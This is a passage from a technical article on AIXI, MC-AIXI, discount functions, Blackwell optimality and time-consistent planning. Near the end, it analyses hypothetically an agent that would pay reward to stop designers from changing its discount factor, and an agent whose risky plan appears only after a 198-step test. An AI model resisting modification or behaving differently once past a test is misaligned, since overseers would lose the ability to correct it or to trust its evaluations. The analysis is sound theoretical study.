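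The difficulty comes more from the mixture than from looking ahead. Leike and Hutter show that an ordinary program can find a policy within ε of the best by cutting off the search at the effective horizon, provided that the agent knows its environment, the percept probabilities add up to 1, and the discount function is computable.

### MC-AIXI

In 2010 Veness and colleagues built what they described as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, usually known as MC-AIXI. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit of the agent's input from the last few bits of its history, and longer trees use more bits along some branches.

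Each leaf of a tree stands for one recent pattern of bits and stores how many zeros and ones have followed it. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the leaf assigns a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit being a one. For example, if three ones and one zero have followed a pattern, the probability is 3.5/5 = 0.7. Larger trees have lower prior weights, as more complex environments do in AIXI. The number of possible trees grows extremely fast with their maximum depth *D*, and averaging over them directly would take on the order of 2^(2^*D*) operations. Context tree weighting, an existing method, computes the same average in a number of operations proportional to *D*.

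The planning half is Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the planner starts at the present history and chooses actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. It samples percepts from the mixture and updates the mixture on them as if they were real. When it reaches a new part of the tree, it chooses random actions up to the horizon, then uses the total reward to revise the estimates along the simulated path. Finally, it undoes the simulated updates to the mixture. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the exact expectimax values.

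The horizons had to be short, from 2 to 12 steps in the experiments, and the agent did not discount within them. The short horizons weakened its reason to explore. In the example with the new option, an undiscounted agent gains from trying it only if it looks at least seven steps ahead, and five of the nine test problems used a horizon of five steps or fewer. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions during learning, at a rate that started at 90% or higher and declined over time. In theory a Bayesian planner needs no separate rule for exploration, but this one did because it couldn't look far enough ahead to see the benefits of exploring.

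One of the test problems, Tiger, shows how the agent handles noisy information. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and −1 for listening, which gives the tiger's position correctly with probability 0.85. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the agent can be about 97% sure which door is safe, and the expected reward for opening it is about 6.7. If each opening starts a new round, an agent that waits until one side leads by two reports averages about 1.08 per step. MC-AIXI, which had to learn the rules from experience, averaged 1.12 over 5,000 test steps, a difference small enough to be chance.

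The other problems included two mazes, a 4 × 4 grid, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a simplified form of poker. With enough experience and computing time, MC-AIXI came close to optimal play on all of them, leaving aside a much harder version of the video game Pacman. It did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever a comparison was possible. The experience it needed ranged from 2,500 steps in one of the mazes to 5 million in poker.

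These results support the learning half of the design more than the planning half. Veness and colleagues also tested a simpler planner that averaged random simulations for each first action without building a tree, and it did about as well on most problems. The clear exception was Extended Tiger, in which the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but has to stand up before opening a door. The full planner earned an average reward of 3.97 per step there, and the simpler one earned −0.97. The researchers suggested that multi-step planning mattered little in most of their problems because they were modest.

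The Pacman game had about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent could see only its immediate surroundings and a few clues about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its scores kept improving with more experience and more simulations. The experiments showed that one could turn the theory into a working program, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of AI development since then.

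### Later designs

Later work has moved more of the calculation from planning into prediction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents AIQI, an agent that predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action if it then continues with its own policy. It predicts with a Bayesian mixture over ways of predicting reward, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It has no model of its environment and does not search a tree.

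Distant rewards make this kind of learning slow because the agent can check a prediction only after the rewards it covers have arrived. At γ = 0.99, the wait is the full effective horizon of 459 steps. AIQI handles this delay by recording completed reward totals in its history at intervals at least that long, with a separate predictor for each possible starting point.

The paper proves that, given suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum. AIXI has no such guarantee. The guarantee depends partly on AIQI taking a random action at a small fixed rate forever, whereas AIXI relies on the value of information to make it explore. The proof also assumes that one of the candidate predictors is correct for AIQI's own behaviour, which is a demanding condition because that behaviour depends on the predictors.

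Genewein and colleagues see a possible link between this work and large language models. Training a network to predict a very wide range of data can be seen as a limited approximation to Bayesian prediction over many environments, to which the AIXI approach would add explicit planning. They regard the argument as incomplete, and it does not establish whether a network trained this way also learns to weigh long-run reward as an expectimax planner does.

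### AIXI as a reference point

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., first posted June 2026) places AIXI at the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks, is lower on the scale. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) ranks above AGI and outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field. The scale is based on the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and real systems can only approach it.

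The researchers use the score as a conceptual guide, not to measure current systems. They note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fair to compare it with a method of training a model, or to compare a trained model with AIXI after AIXI has seen the same training data. A specialised system could still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, since AIXI's advantage appears only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

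Average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. Another problem is that no environment AIXI considers contains an AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a recent extension, addresses this by allowing an agent to reason about environments containing other universal agents.

AIXI is a family of agents, and which one is at the top of the scale depends on the prior and the discount function. Leike shows that changing the prior can make a given Bayesian agent's Legg-Hutter score arbitrarily low, so the ranking depends on the universal machine used to define the score. Two versions of AIXI with the same prior, one with γ = 0.8 and the other with γ = 0.9, can differ on whether to try the new option, and each is optimal under its own discount function.

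## Discount functions and how far ahead they look

A constant factor γ is only one way to weight future reward. In Leike's general definition, a discount function gives each time step t = 1, 2, 3, … a weight γₜ of zero or more, and the weights must have a finite sum. As before, the remaining weight Γₜ is the total weight of step t and all later steps. The effective horizon Hₜ(ε) is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε. The earlier figures of 44 and 459 steps used ε = 1%. Only the ratios between weights affect decisions, so the weights in the table below do not have to start at 1.

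### Four discount functions

The formulas below are Leike's, except that the first term of the subgeometric horizon includes a factor of 2 that he omits. This factor follows from his formula for the remaining weight.

| Discount function | Weight γₜ | Remaining weight Γₜ | Effective horizon Hₜ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | 1/m up to step m, then 0 | (m − t + 1)/m | (m − t + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up |
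| Geometric | γᵗ | γᵗ/(1 − γ) | ln ε / ln γ, rounded up |
| Power, with exponent β > 1 | t^(−β) | about t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | about (ε^(1/(1−β)) − 1) · t |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | about 2e^(−√t) | about 2√t · ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)² |

With ε = 1%, these formulas give the following horizons, in steps:

| Discount function | At step 100 | At step 1,000 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 10,000 | 9,802 | 8,911 | 1 |
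| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 4,603 | 4,603 | 4,603 |
| Subgeometric | about 113 | about 312 | about 942 |
| Power, β = 2 | about 9,900 | about 99,000 | about 990,000 |

Under geometric discounting, the horizon never changes. An agent with a fixed lifetime looks less far ahead as the end approaches, and at its last step it considers only the immediate reward. Under power discounting with exponent 2, the horizon is about 99 times the agent's age, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. This multiple falls to 9 for an exponent of 3 and rises to 9,999 for an exponent of 1.5.

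An agent that grows more far-sighted can plan to delay exploration, as the earlier choice between a familiar reward of 0.6 and an untried option shows. With geometric discounting, the agent tried the new option at once if γ was above 5/6 and otherwise never tried it. Under power discounting with exponent 2, the next step's weight at step t is t²/(t+1)² of the present step's. This ratio rises with t and first exceeds 5/6 at step 11. The agent therefore plans from the start to stay with the familiar option for ten steps and try the new one at the eleventh.

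Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, recommends an exponent of 2. He finds it appealing that the horizon grows in proportion to age, since people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead. He defines the effective horizon with ε = ½, which makes it equal to the agent's age for this exponent, whereas ε = 1% would make it 99 times as long. The choice of ε matters less under geometric discounting, where reducing it from ½ to 1% makes the horizon only about 6.6 times as long (459 steps instead of 69 at γ = 0.99).

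Two discount functions with the same horizon can weight the future differently. At step 5, the power-discounting agent has a 1% horizon of about 450 steps, close to that of an agent with γ = 0.99. But the power-discounting agent places half of its remaining weight on the next 5 steps, while the other agent spreads half over the next 69.

### Steps and clock time

A discount factor applies per step, so the horizon in clock time depends on how long each step lasts. At γ = 0.99, the horizon of 459 steps is under eight minutes if each step lasts a second and about fifteen months if each lasts a day. If a robot is changed to choose actions ten times as often and γ stays the same, its horizon in clock time shrinks to a tenth.

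If an engineer makes each time step a tenth as long, they must replace γ with its tenth root to keep the agent's preferences the same, which turns 0.99 into about 0.999. A factor of 0.99 per day corresponds to about 0.99999988 per second. A factor of 0.99 per second gives a reward one day away a weight of about 10⁻³⁷⁷.

Power discounting has no such built-in time scale, because its horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age, whatever the unit of time. Hutter counts this in its favour. The drawback is that the horizon depends on when the agent started counting. With one-day steps and an exponent of 2, an agent that started a year ago looks about 99 years ahead, while an identical agent that started ten days ago looks less than three years ahead.

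### Reasons for discounting

Discounting keeps total reward finite for an agent that never stops. Every discount function in the table does this, and geometric discounting does it equally well at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.999999, so the need for a finite sum gives no reason to choose one horizon over another.

A chance of dying leads to a particular γ if the chance is known and constant. Lattimore and Hutter note that geometric discounting suits an agent that dies with probability 1−γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. If the chance is constant but unknown, each step the agent survives is evidence that the chance is low. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that, under one standard model of this uncertainty, the weights should fall more slowly than geometrically. A designer also has to avoid counting the same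 danger twice, once in γ and again in the environment.

An interest rate also determines a value of γ. At 5% a year, money due in a year is worth 1/1.05 of the same sum today, which gives a yearly γ of about 0.952 and a 1% horizon of 95 years. But this argument applies to resources the agent can invest, and reward is only a measure of how well the agent is doing. If the agent can invest money to earn more reward later, the environment already includes that growth, and the planner accounts for it without discounting.

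Sometimes a designer wants results sooner. Schultheis and colleagues mention autonomous agents that should find short paths to save time and energy. That is a good reason to prefer early arrival, but lowering γ also reduces the weight of later harm. Someone who wants a delivery robot to arrive ten minutes earlier may care just as much about damage that appears next year. Subtracting a small amount of reward for each minute of travel would express the preference for speed more precisely.

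Discounting can also make learning easier. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, cite earlier work in which it reduced the variance and approximation error that come from distant rewards, and they add that training can become slow and unstable when γ is close to 1. For example, if each reward includes independent noise with variance 1, the discounted sum has variance 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. The effect of errors in the agent's model also grows with γ. If the model overrates one option by 0.01 at every step, it overrates that option's total value by 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 1 at γ = 0.99.

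This last reason comes from the learner's limits, not from what anyone wants the agent to do. A planner that knows its environment and calculates exactly gains nothing from a lower γ. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) observe that in some applications γ is merely an artificial parameter that helps the algorithm. A designer who cares about results over several years may still train an agent with a γ that covers only a few minutes, and the agent then learns to act on a shorter horizon than the designer's.

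### Leaving time preference to the environment

Since these reasons don't determine a single discount function for every case, some researchers prefer to do without one. Lattimore and Hutter attribute to Shane Legg and Hutter the view that an explicit discount function is unnecessary, because the environment can represent both a preference for early reward and the risks of waiting. The agent then adds up its rewards without weighting them. For the sum to stay finite, the theory has to exclude environments that give a steady reward forever, so Lattimore and Hutter require the expected future reward to shrink towards 0 as time passes.

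They consider this approach elegant because it allows much more complicated time preferences than a list of weights can express. But they point out that keeping the discount function is practical, because it gives whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is. Without it, changing the agent's time preference means changing the rewards in its environments, which blurs the model's separation of belief from preference.

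### Average reward

Another way to avoid choosing γ is to rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless life. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain that reward collected in a finite time does not affect this average. In safe-or-gamble, the expected average is 0.75 whether the agent gambles at once or plays safe a million times first.

Average reward is also a poor objective when losses can be permanent. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step but has a probability p at each step of losing all later reward. If p is 0, its average is 1. If p is above 0, the agent will eventually lose everything, so its average is 0, whether p is one in a billion or one in two. An agent that maximises the average would therefore give up almost all its reward to reduce p from one in a billion to 0, but nothing to reduce it from one in two to one in a billion.

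Discounted value, by contrast, falls smoothly as p rises. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 at p = 0, 99.0 at p = 0.0001, and 1.98 at p = 0.5. Average reward makes more sense when the agent can recover from any mistake, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that most recent algorithms for maximising it rely on strong assumptions of this general kind.

### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell introduced a stricter standard in 1962 that takes account of early rewards as well as the long-run average. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some discount factor γ below 1 such that the policy is optimal at that γ and at every higher one below 1. Such a policy always has the highest possible average reward, and it doesn't waste a million steps first. In safe-or-gamble it gambles at once, because that is the best choice for every γ above 2/3.

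However, a policy can maximise average reward without being Blackwell-optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that an earlier theorem about policies that maximise average reward therefore does not apply to agents with γ close to 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy always exists in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof:

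1. If a policy's action depends only on the current state, its value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, because it solves a set of linear equations.
2. The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is always 0, it equals 0 at only finitely many discount factors.
3. There are finitely many such policies and states, so there is a highest γ below 1 at which any two policies change places. Above it, the ranking stays fixed.

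Below that point, raising γ can change the best action and then change it back. In one of their examples, an agent chooses once among three actions. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays nothing now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the one after, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The third pays nothing now, then 8/3, then −16/9.

The first action is best when γ is below 1/4, the second is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is best again above 1/2. At exactly γ = 3/4, the third action ties with the first. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that, with longer sequences of rewards, the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ increases. Making an agent more patient therefore does not always shift its choices in one direction.

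The first action is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it remains optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards. But an agent that plans with γ = 3/4 might choose the third. Only a γ above 3/4 guarantees a Blackwell-optimal choice. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this threshold the problem's Blackwell discount factor, and they prove an upper limit for it in any finite problem whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers.

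For a problem with two states, rewards between 0 and 1, and all rewards and probabilities multiples of 0.1, the limit is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round to 1. The true threshold may be far lower, as in the three-action example, and Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that tighter limits are possible. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1. With limited numerical precision, using a γ extremely close to 1 may amount to selecting policies by coarser standards such as average reward.

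*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses Blackwell optimality in training language models to reason, to define the shortest responses that do not sacrifice accuracy. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 when it finishes with a correct answer, and each unit of text it writes counts as a step. One policy writes 500 units and is right 90% of the time, while another writes 100 and is right 80% of the time. The first policy has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9997. If two policies are equally accurate, the shorter one has the higher value for any γ between 0 and 1.

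A Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist outside finite problems. In Hutter's example, an agent works for s days to earn s² days of holiday. The best s keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for every γ close to 1. Blackwell's proof does not cover AIXI's setting, which has infinitely many states because it treats each history as a separate state.

### When average and discounted value agree

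Hutter's 2006 paper compares average and discounted reward without assuming a finite Markov decision process or an environment free of traps. Keeping the discount function fixed, he compares the average reward from step 1 to step m, as m increases, with the discounted value, on the 0-to-1 scale, of the rewards from step k onwards, as the agent ages and k increases. He proves that if both quantities converge, their limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and any discount function whose weights never increase over time.

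Either limit may fail to exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average tends to ½, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47. If the rewards come in runs that lengthen by one (one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on), the average still tends to ½, but the geometrically discounted value swings between almost 0 and almost 1 because the runs eventually outlast the agent's horizon. Power discounting with exponent 2 gives a limit of ½ for these rewards because its horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more runs. If each run is twice as long as the one before, even the average keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3.

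Which limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the horizon grows with age. Hutter measures this growth using the ratio Γₖ/γₖ, which is closely related to the effective horizon. If the ratio grows at least in proportion to age, a limit for the average guarantees a limit for the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to age, a limit for the discounted value guarantees one for the average. Power discounting meets both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does, while geometric discounting meets only the second condition.

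The theorem compares two measures of the same reward sequence, and agents that maximise different measures can still behave differently. In safe-or-gamble, an agent with γ = 0.5 always plays safe and scores 0.5 on both measures. An agent that maximises average reward gambles at some point, and its expected average is 0.75.

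## When a discount function makes an agent abandon its own plans

A planning agent reconsiders its policy at every step, and the passage of time alone can change which policy it prefers. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward n days away a weight of 1/(1 + κn), where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 1, it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. The agent now values tomorrow's $110 at 110/2 = 55, so it takes the $100, although it has learned nothing in the meantime. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people reverse their preference in the same way. A geometric agent's preference never reverses as time passes. If its daily γ is above 10/11, it prefers the $110 however far away the two payments are.

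An agent is time consistent if it later carries out the plan it earlier judged best. More exactly, in every environment, the policies that are optimal under the discount weights it uses at one step must also be optimal under the weights it uses at any other step. The agent can still respond to new information, because a policy already gives an action for every history.

### Which discount functions are consistent

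Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent deciding at step k gives to reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time consistent exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that:

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t ≥ k

In other words, the agent must use one fixed list of weights all its life, apart from rescaling.

Rescaling is harmless because it multiplies the value of every policy by the same number. Conversely, suppose the weights used at steps 1 and k are not rescalings of each other. Then the relative weight of some two later steps, t₁ and t₂, changes between step 1 and step k. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, construct an environment with a single choice at step k, between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. The agent prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than the weight of t₂ divided by the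 weight of t₁. If r lies between the values of this ratio at steps 1 and k, the agent plans one choice at step 1 and makes the other at step k.

With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1, an agent at step 1 gives step 11 10/11 of the weight of step 10, but at step 10 it gives step 11 only half the weight. If the reward r at step 10 is 0.7, the agent plans at step 1 to wait for the reward of 1 at step 11, but takes the 0.7 when step 10 arrives.

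Suppose weights depend only on delay, so that d(k, t) = f(t − k). Consistency between steps 1 and 2 then requires f(t − 2) = α₂ · f(t − 1) for every t ≥ 2. Each weight is therefore 1/α₂ times the one before, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α₂. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved this in continuous time for a person deciding how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period. He explains that someone who in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that division in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has stayed the same.

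Strotz also distinguished weights that depend on delay from weights that depend on the date. He might care about drinking champagne next 26 September because of how soon it is, or because it is his birthday. Only the first kind of weight changes as the day approaches. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, any weights attached to dates are consistent, so fixed-lifetime, power and subgeometric discounting are all consistent, although none is geometric.

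Suppose an agent can choose between a familiar reward of 0.6 and an untried option. Under power discounting with exponent 2, it plans to try the new option at step 11 and keeps to that plan. If the same weights instead depend on delay, so that a reward n steps away has weight 1/(1 + n)², the best time to try the option is always ten steps away, and the agent never tries it.

### Putting off a growing reward

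Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which inconsistency leaves an agent with no reward. At each step, the agent can wait or collect a single reward, after which it gets nothing more. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

One agent always gives equal weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and none to later ones. At the first step it compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. The next reward is always larger, so the agent waits forever and receives nothing.

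Looking further ahead in the same way doesn't help. An agent that gives equal weight to the next hundred steps always prefers the last reward it can see, and that reward stays equally far away after every step. An agent that considers only the present step takes 1/2 immediately and does better than either. A fixed lifetime also solves the problem, because the end doesn't move. An undiscounted agent with a lifetime of 100 steps collects 100/101 at the last one.

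A geometric agent that waits t steps before collecting gets a value of γᵗ(t + 1)/(t + 2). At γ = 0.9, this is 0.5 for t = 0, 0.6 for t = 1, 0.6075 for t = 2 and 0.583 for t = 3, so the agent plans to wait two steps and collect 3/4. After waiting, it can collect 0.75 immediately or wait one more step for a discounted value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it collects as planned.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that people use moving-horizon agents for many kinds of problem, especially as game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth. MC-AIXI also planned this way. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious inconsistency seems rare among game-playing programs, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits.

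### The cost of small inconsistencies

Many agents are only slightly inconsistent, for example because a computer rounds their discount weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a limit on how much an agent loses, as judged by its first self, by not keeping to its first plan. From each step to the next, the weights of all future steps change by some total amount. The sum of these totals limits the loss, and it can stop once the first self gives no weight to the remaining steps.

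This result covers a planner that discounts consistently but searches only N steps ahead. Each time it moves forward, its search includes one new step, so the total change is that step's weight. At γ = 0.9 and N = 44, these weights are 0.9⁴⁴, 0.9⁴⁵ and so on. They add up to less than 0.1, so the loss is at most about 1% of the value of a steady reward of 1.

For the agent that weights two steps equally, the limit is 2, the most it could earn in two steps, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The limit cannot be tightened in general, because Lattimore and Hutter construct cases where the loss almost reaches it. In a given problem, though, even a small change to the weights may be enough. If the two-step agent gives the second step a weight of 0.9, it stops at the third step, as the fully far-sighted geometric agent does.

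### Treating later selves as other players

An agent that knows its discount weights will change can plan around its later selves as other players in a game. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the first self weights the three steps at 2, 1 and 2, while the second self weights the second and third steps at 3 and 1.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value to first self | Value to second self |
|---|---|---|---|
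| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice left |
| Continue, then take the early reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then hold out | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

If the first self believes its plan will hold, it continues, expecting to get 9. The second self then takes the early reward, which leaves the first self with 5. If the first self foresees this, it stops at once and gets 8.

In an equilibrium among the selves, no self can do better at any history by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium always exists under their usual conditions on actions, percepts and rewards. They first cut off all reward after some step, so that backward induction finds an equilibrium, then move the cut-off later and later. Because the set of policies is compact, some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is an equilibrium of the original problem.

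An agent may have more than one equilibrium policy. The two-step agent with the growing reward has exactly two. Collecting at odd-numbered steps yields 1/2, and collecting at even-numbered steps yields 2/3. The first self acts first, so it can choose the better one here, but Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little work on how selves should choose in general. They regard this as another reason to use consistent discount functions. They also show that an equilibrium policy can differ from anything an ordinary expectimax planner would do with any fixed list of weights.

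Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, cite an earlier finding that an equilibrium may not exist without randomisation, even with finitely many states. This can happen when actions may depend only on the current situation. Consider a chore that gives −1 when done and 3 at the following step, for an agent that weights the present at 1 and a step n steps away at ½ × 0.8ⁿ. Doing the chore now is worth 0.2, leaving it for the next self to do is worth 0.56, and never doing it is worth 0. If every self did the chore, each would rather leave it to the next, and if none did, each would rather do it. If each self does it with probability 0.1, doing it and waiting are both worth 0.2, so no self gains by deviating. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem needs no randomisation because it lets actions depend on the full history, including the date. In this example, doing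 the chore only at every sixth step is also an equilibrium.

Cao and Wang prove that randomised equilibria exist for a broad class of problems with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, but finding them is harder. The usual method, policy iteration, repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) explains that the improvement step generally fails here because the agent is looking for an equilibrium instead of the highest value. Cao and Wang show that a version with a small bonus for randomness converges quickly if discounting is strong enough. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which this version ends up alternating between two policies, even though only one equilibrium exists. This method is therefore least reliable for far-sighted agents. For continuous-time problems,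 *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria as very limited.

### A test in a simulated world

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues looked for these behaviours in a small simulated world. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a route that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. The agent was given the rules and planned by Monte Carlo tree search, looking 7 or 10 steps ahead. Over 200 steps, the far-sighted policy collected a total reward of 33,000 and the short-sighted one 792. The researchers read the agent's plan from its search tree at every step and counted an inconsistency whenever its next action differed from that plan.

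- **Geometric discounting:** The agent was short-sighted at γ = 0.4 and below, far-sighted at 0.6 and above, and erratic at 0.5. It was never inconsistent.
- **Hyperbolic discounting:** The agent was far-sighted at values of κ below 1.8 and short-sighted at 1.8 and above. At exactly 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off on the route, but it never set off.
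- **Power discounting, with exponent 1.01:** The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, switched between the two options for a while, and then followed the route every time. It earned 15,412 and was never inconsistent.

The theory predicts these kinds of behaviour, but the values at which they appeared don't match exact planning. At κ = 1.8, over the agent's ten-step horizon, setting off at once is worth about 101, taking the small reward first about 90, and never leaving it about 9. An exact planner would set off immediately, and would procrastinate only when κ was above about 8. The power-discounting agent should also have been far-sighted from the start, since at the first step the route was worth about 164 and seven small rewards only about 10.

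The search probably missed the route. It adds an exploration term of fixed size to its value estimates, and Lamont and colleagues note that this term can overpower the estimates as power discounting shrinks the weights. An older agent may therefore have found the route because its search explored more widely. The agent did procrastinate and change its policy late in the experiment, but the discount functions may not have been the only cause.

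### Learning with a fixed starting point

An agent with a hyperbolic discount function is consistent if the function runs from the start of the agent's life instead of restarting at each step. Moghimi and colleagues used this approach to correct an earlier method for training neural networks with hyperbolic discounting. The earlier method learned values for several discount factors and averaged them with fixed weights, which in effect restarted the discount function at every step. The corrected version shifts the weights towards the higher discount factors as the episode goes on.

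They compared the two versions on 50 Atari video games, with three training runs per game. The consistent version did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of about 18% and a mean of about 40%. It also did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that knew the time. This suggests that inconsistency hurts performance, but the consistent agent is also more patient later in each game. With κ = 1, a one-step delay reduces a reward's weight by half at the start but by only about a tenth by the tenth step, so some of the gain may come from a longer horizon.

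### Binding later selves and outgrowing tests

An inconsistent agent that foresees that it will change its mind has a reason to restrict its later choices, a strategy Strotz called precommitment. In the three-step example, the first self gets 9 if it can force the second self to hold out and 8 if it can't, so it would give up any amount below 1 for that power. Strotz chose to receive his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people precommit less often than one might expect because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they value keeping their options open. An artificial agent that expects to learn more about its environment would have a similar reason not to precommit.

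Changing an agent's γ over time creates the same conflict. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents that discount geometrically but with a different factor at each step, so their objective keeps changing. Suppose an agent in safe-or-gamble has γ = 0.9, cannot gamble until the next step, and knows that its designers will reduce γ to 0.5 before then. Its later self will play safe. Measured from the next step, the present self values playing safe at 5 and gambling at 6.75, so the difference is worth 0.9 × 1.75, or about 1.58, to it now. It would give up to that much immediate reward to stop the designers from changing γ, or to force its later self to gamble. An agent that assumes its present discount weights will last has no such motive.

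A consistent agent can still surprise its designers if its horizon grows. Suppose a gamble loses some reward once and gains a little at every later step, with the amounts set so that a geometric agent accepts it only if γ is above 0.99. Under power discounting with exponent 2, an agent turns this gamble down until step 199 and then takes it. A test that lasted 198 steps would record only cautious behaviour, but anyone who could read the agent's plan at the first step would find the gamble in it. An inconsistent agent's plan can mislead because the agent may not follow it, as with the hyperbolic agent that always planned to set off on the route soon but never did.

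Geometric discounting with a constant γ avoids both problems, because the agent's preferences between a sooner and a later reward never change with age. Its behaviour can still change as it learns about its environment.

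## Risks that can end the agent's reward

An agent with a constant γ still has to decide how much of its future reward to put at risk. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and can take an extra reward of 1 now, at a probability q that all its later reward stops for good. The later steps are worth γ/(1−γ), so accepting adds 1 and costs q · γ/(1−γ) on average. The agent accepts only if:

q < (1−γ)/γ

The highest risk the agent accepts is about 11% at γ = 0.9, 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. Below γ = 0.5, the later steps are together worth less than 1, so the agent accepts even if it is certain to lose them.

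A patient agent is therefore careful with its own future, and how careful also depends on how much reward it has to lose. If the agent earns a steady reward of r per step and is offered an extra reward of g, the highest probability of losing all future reward that it will accept is g(1−γ)/(rγ). At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns only 0.1 per step will take a 10% risk for an extra reward of 1. The formula leaves out any harm that does not end the agent's reward.

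An agent that refuses any single large risk may still accept a long series of small ones. If the offer is repeated at every step, the largest risk the agent will accept is the same as for a single offer, so an agent with γ = 0.99 accepts a 1% risk every time. It values this policy at 2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 100.5, compared with 100 for always refusing. Its chance of surviving 100 offers is 37%, and its chance of surviving 459 offers, the length of its effective horizon, is 1%.

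A more patient agent is also no more cautious when the possible gain lasts as long as the possible loss. Suppose a gamble either ends the agent's reward or doubles it permanently, starting at the next step. Both outcomes have the same discount weight, so γ cancels and the agent accepts any risk below 50%, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999. If the agent also forfeits the present step's reward by gambling and the risk is 40%, an agent with γ = 0.8 refuses and one with γ = 0.9 accepts.

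### Hazards and discount factors

Some risks are present whether or not the agent accepts them. A hazard h is the chance per step that the agent's reward stops for good. If the agent earns r now and reaches the next step with probability 1−h, then V = r + γ(1−h)V, which gives:

V = r/(1 − γ(1−h))

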